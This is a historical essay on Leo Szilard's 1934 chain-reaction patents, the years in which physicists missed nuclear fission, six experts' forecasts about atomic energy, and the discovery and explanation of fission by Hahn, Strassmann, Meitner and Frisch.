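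Szilard gave the detailed explanation to Mark Oliphant, who worked with Rutherford at Cambridge. After these talks, Szilard dropped a vague plan to give the patents to the Cavendish Laboratory so that scientists, not companies, would control them. When he wrote to Rutherford in 1936, he enclosed a copy of a letter about the patents. His letter to Cockcroft the same day discusses heavy neutrons and a possible industrial revolution but does not contain the words "chain reaction". Rutherford may never have heard the idea in the clean form that Szilard gave it in 1960.

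Industry was no more receptive. In the summer of 1934 Szilard offered the General Electric Company a method of making artificial substitutes for radium for medical use. The company's laboratory replied that the method was not new and would not be profitable. Its staff estimated that the method would produce at most one radioactive atom for every ten trillion particles fired, and Szilard answered that they were wrong by a factor of at least ten million. They had also wrongly credited the Joliot-Curies with Enrico Fermi's discovery that neutrons can make elements radioactive. In October they apologised for that mistake but still declined the offer. Szilard had told them that he had much larger applications in mind but could not move on to those while they disagreed so widely about a small one.

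### What he put in the patent

Szilard's famous patent on the chain reaction is GB 630,726, "Improvements in or relating to the Transmutation of Chemical Elements". He took out another with the same title, GB 440,023, on making radioactive elements with neutrons and separating them chemically. That method works, and he let the patent appear openly in December 1935, unlike the one on the chain reaction. An American counterpart to GB 440,023, *Process of Producing Radio-Active Elements* (Szilard, 1939), followed.

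| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 March 1934 | Szilard files application 7840, which includes a passage on neutron chains |
| 28 June 1934 | He files application 19157, on the chain reaction |
| 4 July 1934 | He files an addition, application 19721 |
| 9 April 1935 | He files the complete specification |
| March 1936 | The Patent Office accepts it and keeps it secret |
| 21 December 1938 | He asks the Admiralty to withdraw it |
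| 26 January 1939 | He cancels the request by telegram |
| 28 September 1949 | The Patent Office publishes it |

Szilard said he aimed to release nuclear energy for power, and to make radioactive substances, through a chain reaction. The chain would be carried by particles with no positive charge and about the mass of a proton "or a multiple thereof", which he called "efficient particles". An undated draft from his papers, *Transmutation of chemical elements*, describes the plant he had in mind. A source of radiation starts the reaction in a hollow sphere of reacting material, pumps drive water or mercury through pipes to carry off the heat, and a boiler supplies steam to a power station. The design is ordinary engineering except for the reacting material, which he had not identified.

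Wellerstein works through the chain that Szilard offered as an example:

¹²C + ²n → ¹³C + ¹n

⁹Be + ¹n → ⁸Be + ²n

Here ¹n is an ordinary neutron and ²n is a dineutron, a pair of neutrons stuck together. Carbon absorbs the pair and emits a single neutron, then beryllium absorbs the single neutron and emits a pair. Each full round turns carbon-12 and beryllium-9 into carbon-13 and beryllium-8 and releases about 3.3 MeV, some 330,000 times the energy a molecule of TNT releases. But each step takes in one particle and emits one, so the reaction never grows, and it stops as soon as the particle escapes or something else absorbs it. The chain also depends on the dineutron, which physicists first reported in 2012 and which is far too unstable to carry a reaction from one nucleus to the next.

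Szilard's other example does multiply:

⁹Be + ¹n → ⁸Be + ¹n + ¹n

The reaction releases two neutrons for each one that enters, which is the condition Szilard recalled thinking of on Southampton Row. But it consumes 1.67 MeV, so the incoming neutron must bring at least that much energy, and the two that leave can share only what remains. After a round or two, none of the neutrons has enough energy to continue the reaction.

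Wellerstein's remark on Restricted Data that the energy loss should have been a hint is a little hard on Szilard, because the figure for the loss comes from modern masses. By the masses that physicists accepted in 1934, a beryllium nucleus could split into two helium nuclei and a neutron and still release energy, and the puzzle was why it stayed together. Szilard supposed that it needed a neutron to "tickle" it. The physicist Hans Bethe later worked out that the accepted mass of helium was wrong. Szilard had a part in the correction. In 1934 he and six colleagues fired X-rays at beryllium and found that freeing a neutron takes between 1.5 and 2 MeV. He did not know that this was also the energy his multiplying reaction would use up. The modern figure is 1.67 MeV.

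The complete specification of April 1935 relies even more on heavy neutrons. Szilard wrote that two isotopes of the neutron were "essential" to obtain a chain, which is false, and he introduced a particle made of four neutrons. He believed he had experimental signs of it, but Wellerstein thinks Szilard was probably misreading the data.

One part of Szilard's work lasted: his idea that the reacting layer has a critical thickness, which he set out how to calculate. Neutrons spread through the material at a rate that depends on their speed and how far they travel between collisions. New neutrons appear at a rate that depends on the average number of collisions needed to make one. Below the critical thickness, the layer loses neutrons faster than it makes them, and the reaction dies away once the source is off. Close to the critical thickness, a weak source can sustain a very strong reaction,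 with a thousand or more neutrons coming out for each one put in. Above it, Szilard wrote in the draft, "we can produce an explosion". He had no number to put in his formula, because the number of collisions needed depends on the element.

In April 1935, W. J. Bowstead, a draughtsman who prepared the drawings, forwarded a list of the patent examiner's queries. The examiner found the discussion of critical thickness unclear and could not see how a great many particles would emerge from a surface where Szilard had set their density at zero (Bowstead, 1935). He also asked what a "neutrino" was.

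### Uranium and thorium

Szilard's application of March 1934 contained a passage that is missing from the published patent. In it he wrote that "pure neutron chains", made of ordinary neutrons alone, are possible only with a "metastable" element, meaning one heavy enough to break into parts and release energy. He gave uranium and thorium as examples because they emit alpha particles, which is evidence that they are unstable, and he added that other elements might be metastable without such evidence.

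Szilard named uranium here because it emits alpha particles, as radium and many other substances do. That property has no bearing on whether a nucleus gives out neutrons when a neutron strikes it. He also had no notion that a nucleus might break in half. In the draft, a neutron hits a metastable nucleus and knocks out one more neutron, leaving a slightly lighter nucleus behind. His favourite example was beryllium, the fourth lightest element. Elsewhere in the filings, uranium is a target for electrons, as a source of X-rays. The passage looks like a prediction of the bomb only when read after 1939, because it mentions uranium, ordinary neutrons and a nucleus that releases energy when it breaks up, all of which match fission.

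Nobody knows who took the passage out. Wellerstein, following the editors of Szilard's collected works, thought that Szilard had removed it. Gene Dannen, a longtime Szilard researcher, disputed this in the comments below the article. He pointed out that the specification filed in April 1935 still mentioned chains of ordinary neutrons, and guessed that the examiner had removed the mention because Szilard raised the idea too late. Wellerstein did not find this plausible. Dannen had once asked the British government for the official file, but officials could not find it.

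### Crank or visionary

Wellerstein concludes in Restricted Data that a reader in 1934 or 1935 could reasonably have dismissed the patent. Szilard had no evidence that any element behaved as he needed, and he relied on particles that nobody had seen. Wellerstein writes that dismissing him as something of a crank before fission was discovered "wouldn't have been wrong". But he credits Szilard with knowing at once what fission meant when he heard of it, because Szilard had spent five years on the problem.

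Dannen thought this gave Szilard too little credit. He said heavy neutrons were a respectable idea because Rutherford had proposed them in 1920, in the same talk as the neutron. He also argued that Szilard's energy balance for beryllium was correct according to the published masses, and that vague terms such as "efficient particles" are good practice in a patent because competitors can more easily avoid a narrow claim. In his view, the patent's sentence about the explosion did refer to a bomb.

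Wellerstein replied that Dannen was using hindsight to pick the correct parts out of a "swamp of wrongness", and that Dannen had not treated Fermi as generously. Wellerstein thought it was fine for Szilard to speculate about heavy neutrons but odd for him to seek a monopoly on processes that needed them. As for the bomb, Szilard would have had to know that the reaction worked, released energy, and ran fast enough to release a great deal of it before the material blew itself apart, and he knew none of this.

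Dannen is right that Szilard was no crank. A competent physicist could have made his mistakes about beryllium and heavy neutrons in 1934, and his treatment of critical thickness was broadly sound. Dannen also noticed a weakness in Wellerstein's explanation of why other physicists were unmoved. The errors in the patent can't have put them off, because it was secret and they had not read it. Dannen thinks they did not believe in atomic energy, and he quotes a remark attributed to Henry Tizard, a British government scientist: "Do you really think that the universe was made in this way?"

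Physicists could ask Szilard which element would sustain a chain reaction without reading his patent. In conversation he answered beryllium, which was wrong. His letters of 1936 also support Wellerstein. Szilard told Cockcroft that an important industrial development depended on whether heavy neutrons exist. If they did not, he wrote, nuclear physics would have only very limited uses in industry, and physicists need not concern themselves with such patents. Heavy neutrons do not exist in any form that would have helped him, so by his own test his colleagues had no reason to worry about the patents.

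Dannen's case is stronger for the search that Weizmann could not fund. Szilard proposed to test every element, so the search would have included uranium whatever he believed about it. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein conceded to Katja Grace that this "wasn't a terrible idea", though he doubted Szilard's skill as an experimenter. The search would have cost £2,000 and did not require anyone to accept Szilard's theory. It was reasonable for Blackett and the others to disbelieve in the chain reaction, but less clearly reasonable to think it not worth testing.

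Szilard's 1934 filings reach only the third of the six stages, a self-sustaining process conceived on paper. He had no real substance for the fourth stage, and so nothing to measure for the fifth. The critical thickness bears on the sixth, which concerns size, but it remained an unsolved formula. The patent was not a credible warning either. It reached the Admiralty, which was able to act, and one sentence in it mentions an explosion, but it lacked a mechanism that other experts could check, partly because Szilard didn't have one and partly because he had made sure that they would not see the patent.

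### What the secrecy was for

Szilard later explained why he had wanted the patent kept secret. In 1957 he wrote to the author Samuel Glasstone that he had been convinced a working chain reaction could set off "violent explosions", and in his *Reminiscences* he said he knew what it would mean because he had read Wells. British law let an inventor assign a patent to the government and have it kept secret, so he assigned his to the Admiralty and took no payment.

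His writing from the 1930s is less definite. He told Cockcroft in May 1936 that references to heavy neutrons in a patent were "either misleading or dangerous", and that he had taken care to keep such patents from being published. He wanted scientists with no financial interest to have some influence over the development. He called it socially dangerous in one letter and politically dangerous in another, written six days later. If the particle of four neutrons existed, one of the consequences was "rather frightening", and he thought it might be better not to publish on the subject. He declined to speak about his work to a Cambridge physics club for much the same reason. He admitted that he was quite likely exaggerating. He never said what the frightening consequence was. An explosion is the natural guess, given the draft, but in the letters he discussed industry and did not mention weapons.

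Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard used the secret patent to attract official attention, hoping that the technical and security people who handled a military patent would fund the research. If that was his plan, it failed, because they weren't interested. Szilard may well have hoped for this, since he was looking for money elsewhere. But when he explained to Cockcroft in 1936 why he had gone to a government department, he talked about control and keeping the patent unpublished, and did not mention funding.

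Germany probably mattered less to Szilard in 1934 than it did in 1939. Wellerstein doubts that he was as worried about the Germans then, or that he thought anybody else was working on his idea. Szilard did expect a war. When Oxford offered him a fellowship in 1935, he wrote to Polanyi that he would stay in England until one year before the war began, and then move to New York. Friends passed the letter round as a joke. He moved at the beginning of 1938. But none of his writings from these years connects the coming war with a German atomic bomb.

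### Beryllium, indium and the Admiralty

Szilard did manage some experiments, starting in the summer of 1934 at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, which let him use its radium while the staff were away. He and T. A. Chalmers, a young physicist there, showed that gamma rays from radium release neutrons from beryllium. The work earned him a reputation in nuclear physics at Oxford, though not, as he put it, "in the eyes of Cambridge". It also gave him a source of slow neutrons, which he used in 1939 to look for neutrons from uranium.

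After Bethe's correction beryllium was out of the running, and Szilard turned to indium, a soft metal about halfway along the list of elements. Indium has two natural isotopes. If each of them absorbs a neutron, two radioactive products should form, with two rates of decay, but in 1935 he and Chalmers reported three. The extra one suggested that neutrons might be doing something more than sticking to the nucleus, perhaps splitting something off. (Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard wanted to start with iridium, which looks like a slip for indium.)

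The puzzle lasted until 1938, three years in all, when Szilard solved it with Maurice Goldhaber and another colleague at the cyclotron in Rochester, New York. The neutrons were leaving some ordinary indium nuclei in an excited state, and these nuclei then slowly gave off their extra energy. They had not split, and the number of neutrons had not increased.

Szilard had not tested uranium. Dannen thinks this was his real mistake, and that it came from respect for better experimenters. Fermi in Rome and Otto Hahn and Lise Meitner in Berlin had bombarded uranium with neutrons and reported new, heavier elements, and Szilard accepted their conclusion.

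On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to suggest withdrawing the patent, because he could not make the process work. That same month in Berlin, Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Szilard heard the news in January from the physicist Eugene Wigner, whom he was visiting in Princeton. Szilard realized that the fragments of the split uranium nuclei ought to give off neutrons, and on 26 January 1939 he telegraphed the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

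## Expert predictions and the missed discovery of fission, 1934 to 1938

In the spring of 1934, while Szilard was patenting a chain reaction without knowing which element could sustain it, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began firing neutrons at uranium. Some of the uranium nuclei split in two, but nobody realized this until the end of 1938. Until then, physicists and chemists in Rome, Berlin and Paris studied the fragments and took most of them for new elements heavier than uranium. In the same years, several leading physicists made public predictions about atomic energy, and most thought it would never be practical.

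### Artificial radioactivity

Fermi's work grew out of a discovery in Paris in January 1934, when Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie made an ordinary element radioactive. They were bombarding aluminium with alpha particles, which made it give off neutrons and positrons (particles like electrons but with a positive charge). Irène Joliot-Curie explained in *Conférence Nobel* (1935) that all the nuclear reactions people had produced until then stopped as soon as the bombardment did. This time, after they took the alpha source away, the aluminium kept giving off positrons at a rate that halved every three minutes.

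They explained it in two steps:

²⁷Al + ⁴He → ³⁰P + neutron

³⁰P → ³⁰Si + positron

The aluminium nucleus absorbs an alpha particle, expels a neutron and becomes a form of phosphorus that does not exist in nature. The phosphorus then decays into ordinary silicon. The experimenters had at most a few million atoms of the phosphorus, far too few to weigh, so they tracked it by its radioactivity. They dissolved the aluminium foil in hydrochloric acid and found that the radioactive substance escaped with the hydrogen gas, as phosphorus does. They had about six minutes for the chemistry before too many of the atoms had decayed.

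The couple's results reached the French Academy of Sciences on 15 January, less than four days after they first saw the effect, according to a notice by the Academy. They had narrowly missed discovering the neutron two years before. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *France and Fission*, the historian Spencer Weart describes Frédéric dancing around the room and saying that they had been too late for the neutron and the positron, but "Now, we are on time." By December 1935 physicists had made more than fifty artificial radioactive substances, more than occur in nature.

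### Uranium in Rome

Fermi used neutrons, as the Joliot-Curies had suggested, to reach heavy nuclei as well. His source was a small glass tube of beryllium powder and radon that gave about a million neutrons a second. Fermi (1934) reported in *Possible Production of Elements of Atomic Number Higher than 92* that by June his group had tried 68 elements and made 47 of them radioactive.

Sometimes the neutron knocked a proton or an alpha particle out of the nucleus, which left an element one or two places lower in the periodic table. In other cases the nucleus kept the neutron. It then had too many neutrons, so one of them turned into a proton and the nucleus emitted an electron, or beta particle. The extra proton made it the next element up. Uranium, number 92, was the heaviest known element, so a uranium nucleus that went through this process should become element 93.

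Irradiated uranium did emit beta particles, but the pattern was more complicated than Fermi expected. Element 93 should have shown one half-life (the time in which half the atoms decay), or two if it decayed into element 94. Fermi found at least five: about 10 seconds, 40 seconds, 13 minutes, and two or more between 40 minutes and a day.

Fermi concentrated on the substance with a 13-minute half-life. When he added a manganese salt to the uranium solution and turned it into solid manganese dioxide, much of the 13-minute activity left the solution with the solid. He showed that uranium, protactinium, thorium, actinium, radium, bismuth and lead did not behave this way, and he also ruled out elements 86 and 87. The substance might therefore be an element beyond uranium. Chemists expected element 93 to resemble manganese and rhenium, so the manganese result seemed to fit.

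Fermi admitted that the chemical evidence was not very strong and thought it "premature to form any definite hypothesis". Badash and colleagues relate that the Italian press announced the new elements anyway, and newspapers around the world repeated the story. In December 1938 Fermi received a Nobel Prize, partly for demonstrating the existence of new radioactive elements. In *On the belated discovery of fission* (2015), the physicist Michael Pearson identifies the supposed element 93 as technetium, element 43, a fragment of split uranium. Technetium sits directly below manganese in the periodic table, so it behaved much as Fermi expected element 93 would.

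### Noddack's suggestion

The German chemist Ida Noddack criticized Fermi's reasoning within months, in her 1934 paper "On Element 93". Cordeiro, Ferreira and Soares (2025) include a full Portuguese translation of it in *Fissão nuclear e transurânicos em nove traduções*. Noddack had discovered rhenium with her husband Walter in the 1920s, and *On the Discovery of Fission*, a letter in the journal Inference, describes her as largely his unpaid collaborator.

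Noddack called Fermi's proof invalid because he had checked the elements from uranium down only as far as lead, without explaining why he stopped there, and had left out polonium, element 84. She thought he should have compared his substance with every known element. To show why, she dissolved a few milligrams of almost every stable element in nitric acid and repeated his manganese procedure. The precipitate carried down nearly all of the titanium, tungsten, platinum and several other elements, and in a separate test it carried down nearly all the polonium, so the fact that Fermi's substance precipitated with manganese proved very little.

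As another explanation, Noddack wrote that when neutrons hit heavy nuclei, "it is conceivable that the nucleus breaks up into several large fragments" (English version quoted in Ptak, 2012). The fragments would be isotopes of known elements far from uranium in the periodic table. This describes fission four years before it was discovered. But Noddack gave the idea a single paragraph, with no calculation of the energy, no account of how a nucleus might break and no test for the fragments, and she did not follow it up herself.

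Noddack had good reason to be wary of claims about new elements that year. The engineer Odolen Koblic had announced that he had found element 93, which he named bohemium, in water used to wash uranium ore. He withdrew the claim after samples he sent to Noddack turned out to contain tungsten and vanadium.

### Why physicists did not pursue it

Pearson points out that most physicists did not know the journal in which Noddack published. This probably explains why Szilard never heard of her suggestion, but not why researchers working on uranium failed to pursue it. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, nearly all the important groups knew of the paper, including those in Rome, Paris and Berlin, and Noddack sent the Italians a copy. Fermi's group later ruled out polonium, one of the elements she had said they failed to eliminate, but did not test her idea that the nucleus had broken up.

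Ida Noddack's reputation may have led other scientists to ignore her. She and her husband had claimed to have discovered element 43, which they named masurium, but never produced convincing evidence. Emilio Segrè, a member of Fermi's group, suggested in a 1967 interview that this had made people suspect the couple of rushing out claims. Other writers say that colleagues found her unpleasant and regarded her as a Nazi. But the couple had high standing as chemists. Cordeiro and colleagues count four Nobel nominations between 1932 and 1937, and the German Chemical Society's biography *Ida Noddack* records that in 1931 she became the first woman to receive the Liebig medal from the society's predecessor. It seems unlikely that every group ignored her because of her reputation.

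The better explanation is that the idea looked physically impossible. No reaction had ever ejected anything heavier than an alpha particle from a nucleus. In December 1935, more than a year after Noddack's paper, Irène Joliot-Curie listed the particles that come out of exploding atoms as protons, alpha rays and neutrons.

George Gamow's theory of alpha decay gave this experience a theoretical basis. Two parts of a nucleus must get through an electrical barrier to separate, and their chance of doing so falls exponentially as the product of their charges rises. That product is 2 × 90 = 180 for an alpha particle leaving uranium and 46 × 46 = 2,116 for two equal halves. Pearson calculates that, on this theory, a slow neutron is 10⁴⁵³ times less likely to split uranium into equal halves than to release an alpha particle. Until 1936 most physicists accepted the mistaken assumption behind this calculation,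 that the neutron strikes one ready-made cluster inside the nucleus and pushes it out while the other particles stay put.

Testimony from the time supports this explanation. In February 1939, Meitner and Frisch wrote in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* that people had considered the formation of much lighter elements before but had always rejected it "for physical reasons" while the chemical evidence was unclear. Meitner had led the Berlin work on uranium and was writing within weeks of the discovery, so her account deserves more weight than a motive that Segrè suggested almost thirty years later.

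Fermi and the others had good reasons to doubt Noddack, but they could have tested her idea easily. The fragments of a split nucleus fly apart with so much energy that they produce very large electrical pulses in an ionization chamber, a gas-filled detector. Pearson argues that looking for these pulses was no harder in 1935 than in 1939, when Otto Frisch did it. Fermi set up a similar experiment to look for alpha particles, but he wrapped the uranium in thin aluminium foil to block the alpha particles it emits naturally, and the foil stopped the fragments too. Other groups apparently saw the large pulses and blamed faulty electronics.

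Physicists could also have worked out what fission would release before it was discovered. By 1936 Carl von Weizsäcker, Hans Bethe and Robert Bacher had a formula for the masses of nuclei, which can be used to calculate that splitting a uranium nucleus yields about 200 MeV. Heavy nuclei also need more neutrons for each proton than lighter ones do. Uranium-238 has 146 neutrons and 92 protons, a ratio of about 1.6, while stable nuclei of roughly half its weight have ratios of about 1.3 to 1.5. The fragments would therefore have extra neutrons, which might split more uranium. Nobody seems to have done this calculation for uranium before the discovery, presumably because physicists believed it could not split.

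### Berlin and Paris

Fermi's group gave up its uranium work in 1935. Meitner continued the work in Berlin with the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, and Irène Joliot-Curie worked on it in Paris with Pavel Savić. Both groups found more half-lives as their chemistry improved. By 1937 the Berlin group had at least nine. To explain them all, it had to assume that there was a series of elements beyond uranium and that single isotopes existed in several long-lived states with different half-lives, which was very unusual.

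Physicists and chemists each relied on the other's mistake. The physicists assumed that uranium could turn only into elements close to it, while the chemists expected elements beyond uranium to resemble metals such as rhenium and platinum, and kept finding substances that did. Elements beyond uranium actually belong to a separate family, the actinides. The historian Ruth Lewin Sime (2015), in *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission*, argues that physicists had no pressing reason to question their ideas while leading radiochemists like Hahn were certain of the new elements. Pearson (2015) replied under the same title that a correct periodic table might not have changed anything, since the growing number of half-lives was already a warning. He blames Fermi's successors more than Fermi, because they accepted the new elements uncritically as the anomalies accumulated.

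The Berlin group may have found evidence of fission in 1936. Strassmann thought he had detected barium, element 56, in irradiated uranium, and Meitner reportedly told him to leave such things to the physicists and throw his results "in the garbage can". The story comes from a 1981 biography of Strassmann, so her exact words are uncertain. In July 1938 Joliot-Curie and Savić found a substance with a half-life of 3.5 hours that behaved like lanthanum, element 57. It was lanthanum, but they could not believe that a uranium nucleus had lost 35 units of charge. They tried to identify it as actinium, element 89, which has similar chemistry, and when that failed they had no other candidate. Pearson judges from Savić's later recollections that Savić would soon have recognized fission if someone had reminded him of Noddack's paper.

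That November Hahn and Strassmann found three more series of decays and attributed them to radium, element 88. To become radium, a uranium nucleus would have to emit two alpha particles at once, which physicists also thought impossible. A month later they found that the substance they had taken for radium was barium.

### Six predictions

None of the well-known forecasts of these years considered this work as a source of energy. Badash and colleagues collected six of the forecasts. *Einstein's 1934 two-blackboard derivation of energy-mass equivalence* (Topper and Vincent, 2007) gives a fuller text of Einstein's.

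| Who and when | Prediction | Reason | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein, 28 December 1934 | "absolutely (or at least nearly) sure" that practical use would be impossible | Releasing any energy costs a great deal of energy | News conference, reported at the time |
| Lev Landau, 1934 | If a neutron reaction turns up "that releases secondary neutrons, one is all set" | Charged particles looked hopeless; such a reaction would be different | Rudolf Peierls's memory, published in 1979 |
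| Frédéric Joliot, 12 December 1935 | Scientists will achieve "veritable chemical chain reactions" | The ever faster progress of science | Nobel lecture |
| Arthur Eddington, 1935 | No "more than a dream for idle moments" | No technical reason in the passage Badash and colleagues quote | His book *New Pathways in Science* |
| Niels Bohr, January 1936 | With more knowledge, "the remoter this goal seems to become" | Even an impact violent enough to explode a nucleus would not give usable energy | Address, printed in Nature that February |
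| H. C. Dickinson, January 1939 | "possible, but unattainable practically" | Particle accelerators are too inefficient | US government report |

Einstein was in Pittsburgh to lecture on the equivalence of mass and energy, and reporters asked him whether anyone could put it to practical use. He said he was no prophet, and compared the attempt to shooting birds in the dark in a place with few birds. A local headline read "Atom Energy Hope is Spiked by Einstein". Rutherford had made the same argument about wasted protons. It was correct for charged particles, but Einstein did not mention neutrons, which Fermi had been using for most of the year.

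Dickinson, who ran the heat and power division of the US National Bureau of Standards, relied on the same argument four years later. He calculated that a pound of matter, converted completely into energy, would run a 1,000-horsepower motor for more than 1,700 years. Turning a pound of hydrogen into helium would run it for fifteen years. He warned that an uncontrolled release of this energy would look like a new star from other solar systems, but he thought accelerators wasted too much energy for anyone to get that far.

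Bohr proposed a new theory of the nucleus, in which a neutron entering a heavy nucleus quickly shares its energy with all the particles there instead of striking a single cluster. The neutron brings in about 7 MeV, or only 0.03 MeV for each of the 239 particles in uranium-238 with a neutron added. A particle can escape only if enough of the energy happens to collect on it again. Bohr thought a nucleus might throw out several particles, or even explode, if it were hit far more violently than anyone could manage at the time.

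Frisch and Meitner later used this theory to explain fission, so Bohr was closer to the answer than anybody else on the list. But he had no way for the whole nucleus to change shape and divide. Gamow had compared the nucleus to a drop of liquid in 1930, and a drop that wobbles enough can pinch in two, but Bohr and Fritz Kalckar treated the nucleus as an elastic solid when they studied its vibrations in 1937. A slow neutron supplies enough energy to split uranium, without the violent impacts Bohr had in mind.

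Unlike the other pessimists, Eddington worried about the consequences. He wrote that "unlimited energy means unlimited power for war and destruction", and described the danger as a tiny but ominous cloud on the horizon.

Joliot was the most confident of the six. In his Nobel lecture, *Chemical Evidence of the Transmutation of Elements* (Joliot, 1935), he said that explosive transmutations spreading through matter would release an enormous amount of usable energy, and that if they spread to every element on the planet, the result would be a cataclysm. He suggested that stars that suddenly flare up might be cases of this, and he hoped that researchers would take the necessary precautions. Joliot named a specific harm on one of the most prominent platforms in science, but he gave no mechanism that anyone could check. His only argument was that science had been advancing faster and faster. The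 disaster he described, an explosion running through ordinary matter, was the same one raised in 1903. Millikan had argued against it in 1928, but the measured masses he relied on did not rule it out, because they also showed that light nuclei would release energy by joining together.

Landau's remark is the best forecast of the six, if he made it. Peierls recalled that when Landau was asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, his answer gave the exact condition that uranium turned out to meet. Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, treats this answer as an independent discovery of the neutron chain reaction. The evidence for so strong a description is thin. Landau published nothing on the subject at the time, and Peierls's account appeared forty-five years later, long after Peierls had helped persuade the British government that a bomb was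 possible. He may have remembered Landau's point correctly but stated it more neatly than Landau did.

### What the forecasters had in common

Einstein and Dickinson both assumed that the experimenter must supply the energy for every particle fired. Bohr argued differently, but he also asked how hard one would have to hit a nucleus from outside. None of the three considered a reaction that produces the particles needed to continue it, or a nucleus so close to splitting that a slow neutron would be enough. In the same month as Bohr's address, Rutherford at least told an audience that a supply of slow neutrons that took little energy to produce would change the outlook.

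Badash and colleagues argue that the optimists reasoned in much the same way, hoping to make known processes more efficient. They say nobody anticipated a new phenomenon such as fission, because no scientist was prepared to believe that an atom could break into large pieces. Their account fits Ernest Lawrence well, who wanted to hit more nuclei with better machines. It fits Szilard and Landau less well, because each described a reaction nobody had seen and said what it would have to do. Noddack is a clearer exception, since she suggested in print that a nucleus might break into large pieces.

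But Noddack wrote about identifying elements and did not mention energy, while Szilard was looking for spare neutrons and did not imagine a nucleus breaking up into large pieces. Pearson believes that Szilard would have pursued Noddack's suggestion if he had heard of it. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, since Szilard wanted to test all ninety-two elements. Uranium had been undergoing a suitable reaction in laboratories since 1934, but physicists still knew of no suitable substance. Dickinson's report came out in January 1939, the same month as Hahn and Strassmann's paper on barium.

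## The discovery of fission and the search for its neutrons, December 1938 to April 1939

In December 1938, Hahn and Strassmann were trying to confirm that neutrons turn a little uranium into radium. They found barium instead, which is only a little over half as heavy as uranium. Less than four weeks later, physicists had worked out that the uranium nucleus splits in two and had confirmed it with a different kind of experiment. By the end of April, groups in Paris and New York had found that the split releases enough neutrons to make Szilard's chain reaction look possible.

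### Barium where there should have been radium

Hahn and Strassmann added ordinary barium to a solution of the irradiated uranium and then turned the barium into a solid, much as Fermi had done with manganese. Radium reacts almost exactly like barium, so any radium would come out of the solution with it.

Hahn and Strassmann first had to check that solid barium chloride did not pick up radioactive elements other than radium or barium. *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation* (Hahn and Strassmann, 1939) describes their tests on known materials. From ordinary uranium and its decay products, which gave about 400,000 counts a minute, the barium chloride picked up only 14. From actinium that gave 2,500 counts, it picked up 3. Yet the barium chloride from irradiated uranium was clearly radioactive, and it contained at least three substances, with half-lives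 of about 14 minutes, 86 minutes and 250 to 300 hours. By elimination, these had to be radium or barium, and the two chemists at first set barium aside as "altogether too unlikely".

Radium was hard to explain too, so Hahn and Strassmann tried to separate the supposed radium from the barium. When barium bromide crystallizes slowly, the crystals take up a larger fraction of any radium in the solution than of the barium, and chemists had long used this to concentrate radium. The new substances stayed spread evenly through the barium, whichever barium salt the two chemists used.

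Hahn and Strassmann then checked their technique on two genuine isotopes of radium, which concentrated as expected. Finally they mixed one of these, called mesothorium 1, with the longest-lived of the new substances and crystallized them together. The mesothorium became more concentrated and the new substance did not. Since both had gone through the same solution and the same crystals, a fault in the procedure could hardly explain the difference. In a similar test, the substance into which one of the new products decayed parted company with genuine actinium, so it was presumably lanthanum, the element after barium. (Joliot-Curie and Savić had been unable to identify a similar product that summer.)

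At eleven at night on 19 December, Hahn wrote from his laboratory to Lise Meitner, the only person he told at first. Meitner, an Austrian of Jewish origin, had worked with him until July, when she fled to the Netherlands and then Sweden because Germany's annexation of Austria had put her in danger. In letters quoted in *Bringing the news of fission to America* (Stuewer, 1985), Hahn told her that he and Strassmann kept coming to "the frightful conclusion" that their radium behaved like barium. Two days later he wrote that they could not "hush up" the results, "even if they are perhaps physically absurd".

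The journal received their paper on 22 December and published it on 6 January. Most of it is about the half-lives of "radium isotopes". They report the barium result near the end, after saying that they are publishing it "rather hesitantly". They wrote that as chemists they should replace the symbols for radium, actinium and thorium in their scheme with those for barium, lanthanum and cerium. But as "nuclear chemists" who worked close to physics, they could not yet take "such a drastic step", and they acknowledged that "a series of unusual coincidences" might have misled them.

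The experiment with the mixture had made coincidence unlikely, and Hahn and Strassmann's doubts came from physics. They soon dropped these doubts, and by 10 February they had published a second paper, whose title begins "Verification of the Creation of Radioactive Barium Isotopes" in the translation listed in AIP's *Reprinted articles*.

### A drop that pinches in two

Hahn had begun to guess at the explanation himself. On 28 December he sent Meitner what he called a "new fantasy" that uranium-239 (uranium-238 with a neutron added) might burst into barium and element 43. The mass numbers add up, since 138 + 101 = 239, but the charges total 56 + 43 = 99, and uranium has only 92. Hahn saw this, supposed that some neutrons would have to turn into protons, and asked whether that was energetically possible.

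Meitner was spending Christmas in the small Swedish town of Kungälv with her nephew Otto Frisch, a physicist from Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. Frisch later recalled that they discussed the problem on a walk in the snow and stopped to calculate on scraps of paper.

Meitner and Frisch pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid. Surface tension pulls a drop into a ball, but electric charge makes its parts repel one another and so counteracts the tension. Frisch estimated that in a nucleus the repulsion would cancel the surface tension at about element 100. Uranium, at 92, was therefore barely stable in shape. A neutron that entered it could set it wobbling until it stretched, formed a waist and pinched into two smaller drops. A drop that changes shape as a whole doesn't have to tunnel through the electrical barrier that had made the escape of large fragments look impossible in Gamow's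 theory.

If one fragment is barium, with charge 56, the other must be krypton, with charge 36. Two charges Z₁ and Z₂ whose centres lie a distance d apart store an energy of

E = Z₁Z₂e²/d,

where e is the charge of one proton. Just after the split the fragments are almost touching, so d is roughly the sum of their radii, about 1.4 × 10⁻¹² cm. With 56 × 36 = 2,016 for the charges, E comes to about 200 MeV, which the fragments pick up as speed when they fly apart.

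Meitner used the known masses of nuclei to calculate whether the split could supply that energy. Two medium-weight nuclei together weigh less than one uranium nucleus by about a fifth of the mass of a proton, which by E = mc² is also equivalent to about 200 MeV. The first estimate depends on the size and charge of nuclei and the second on their masses, so the agreement was strong evidence for the explanation. If the missing mass had been equivalent to only 50 MeV, the explanation would have failed.

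Frisch told Bohr on 3 January and described the conversation to Meitner in a letter the same day. It lasted five minutes. Bohr agreed at once and was only astonished that he had not thought of it earlier. (His famous outburst, "Oh, what fools we have been!", comes from Frisch's much later memory, which also put the meeting on the wrong day.)

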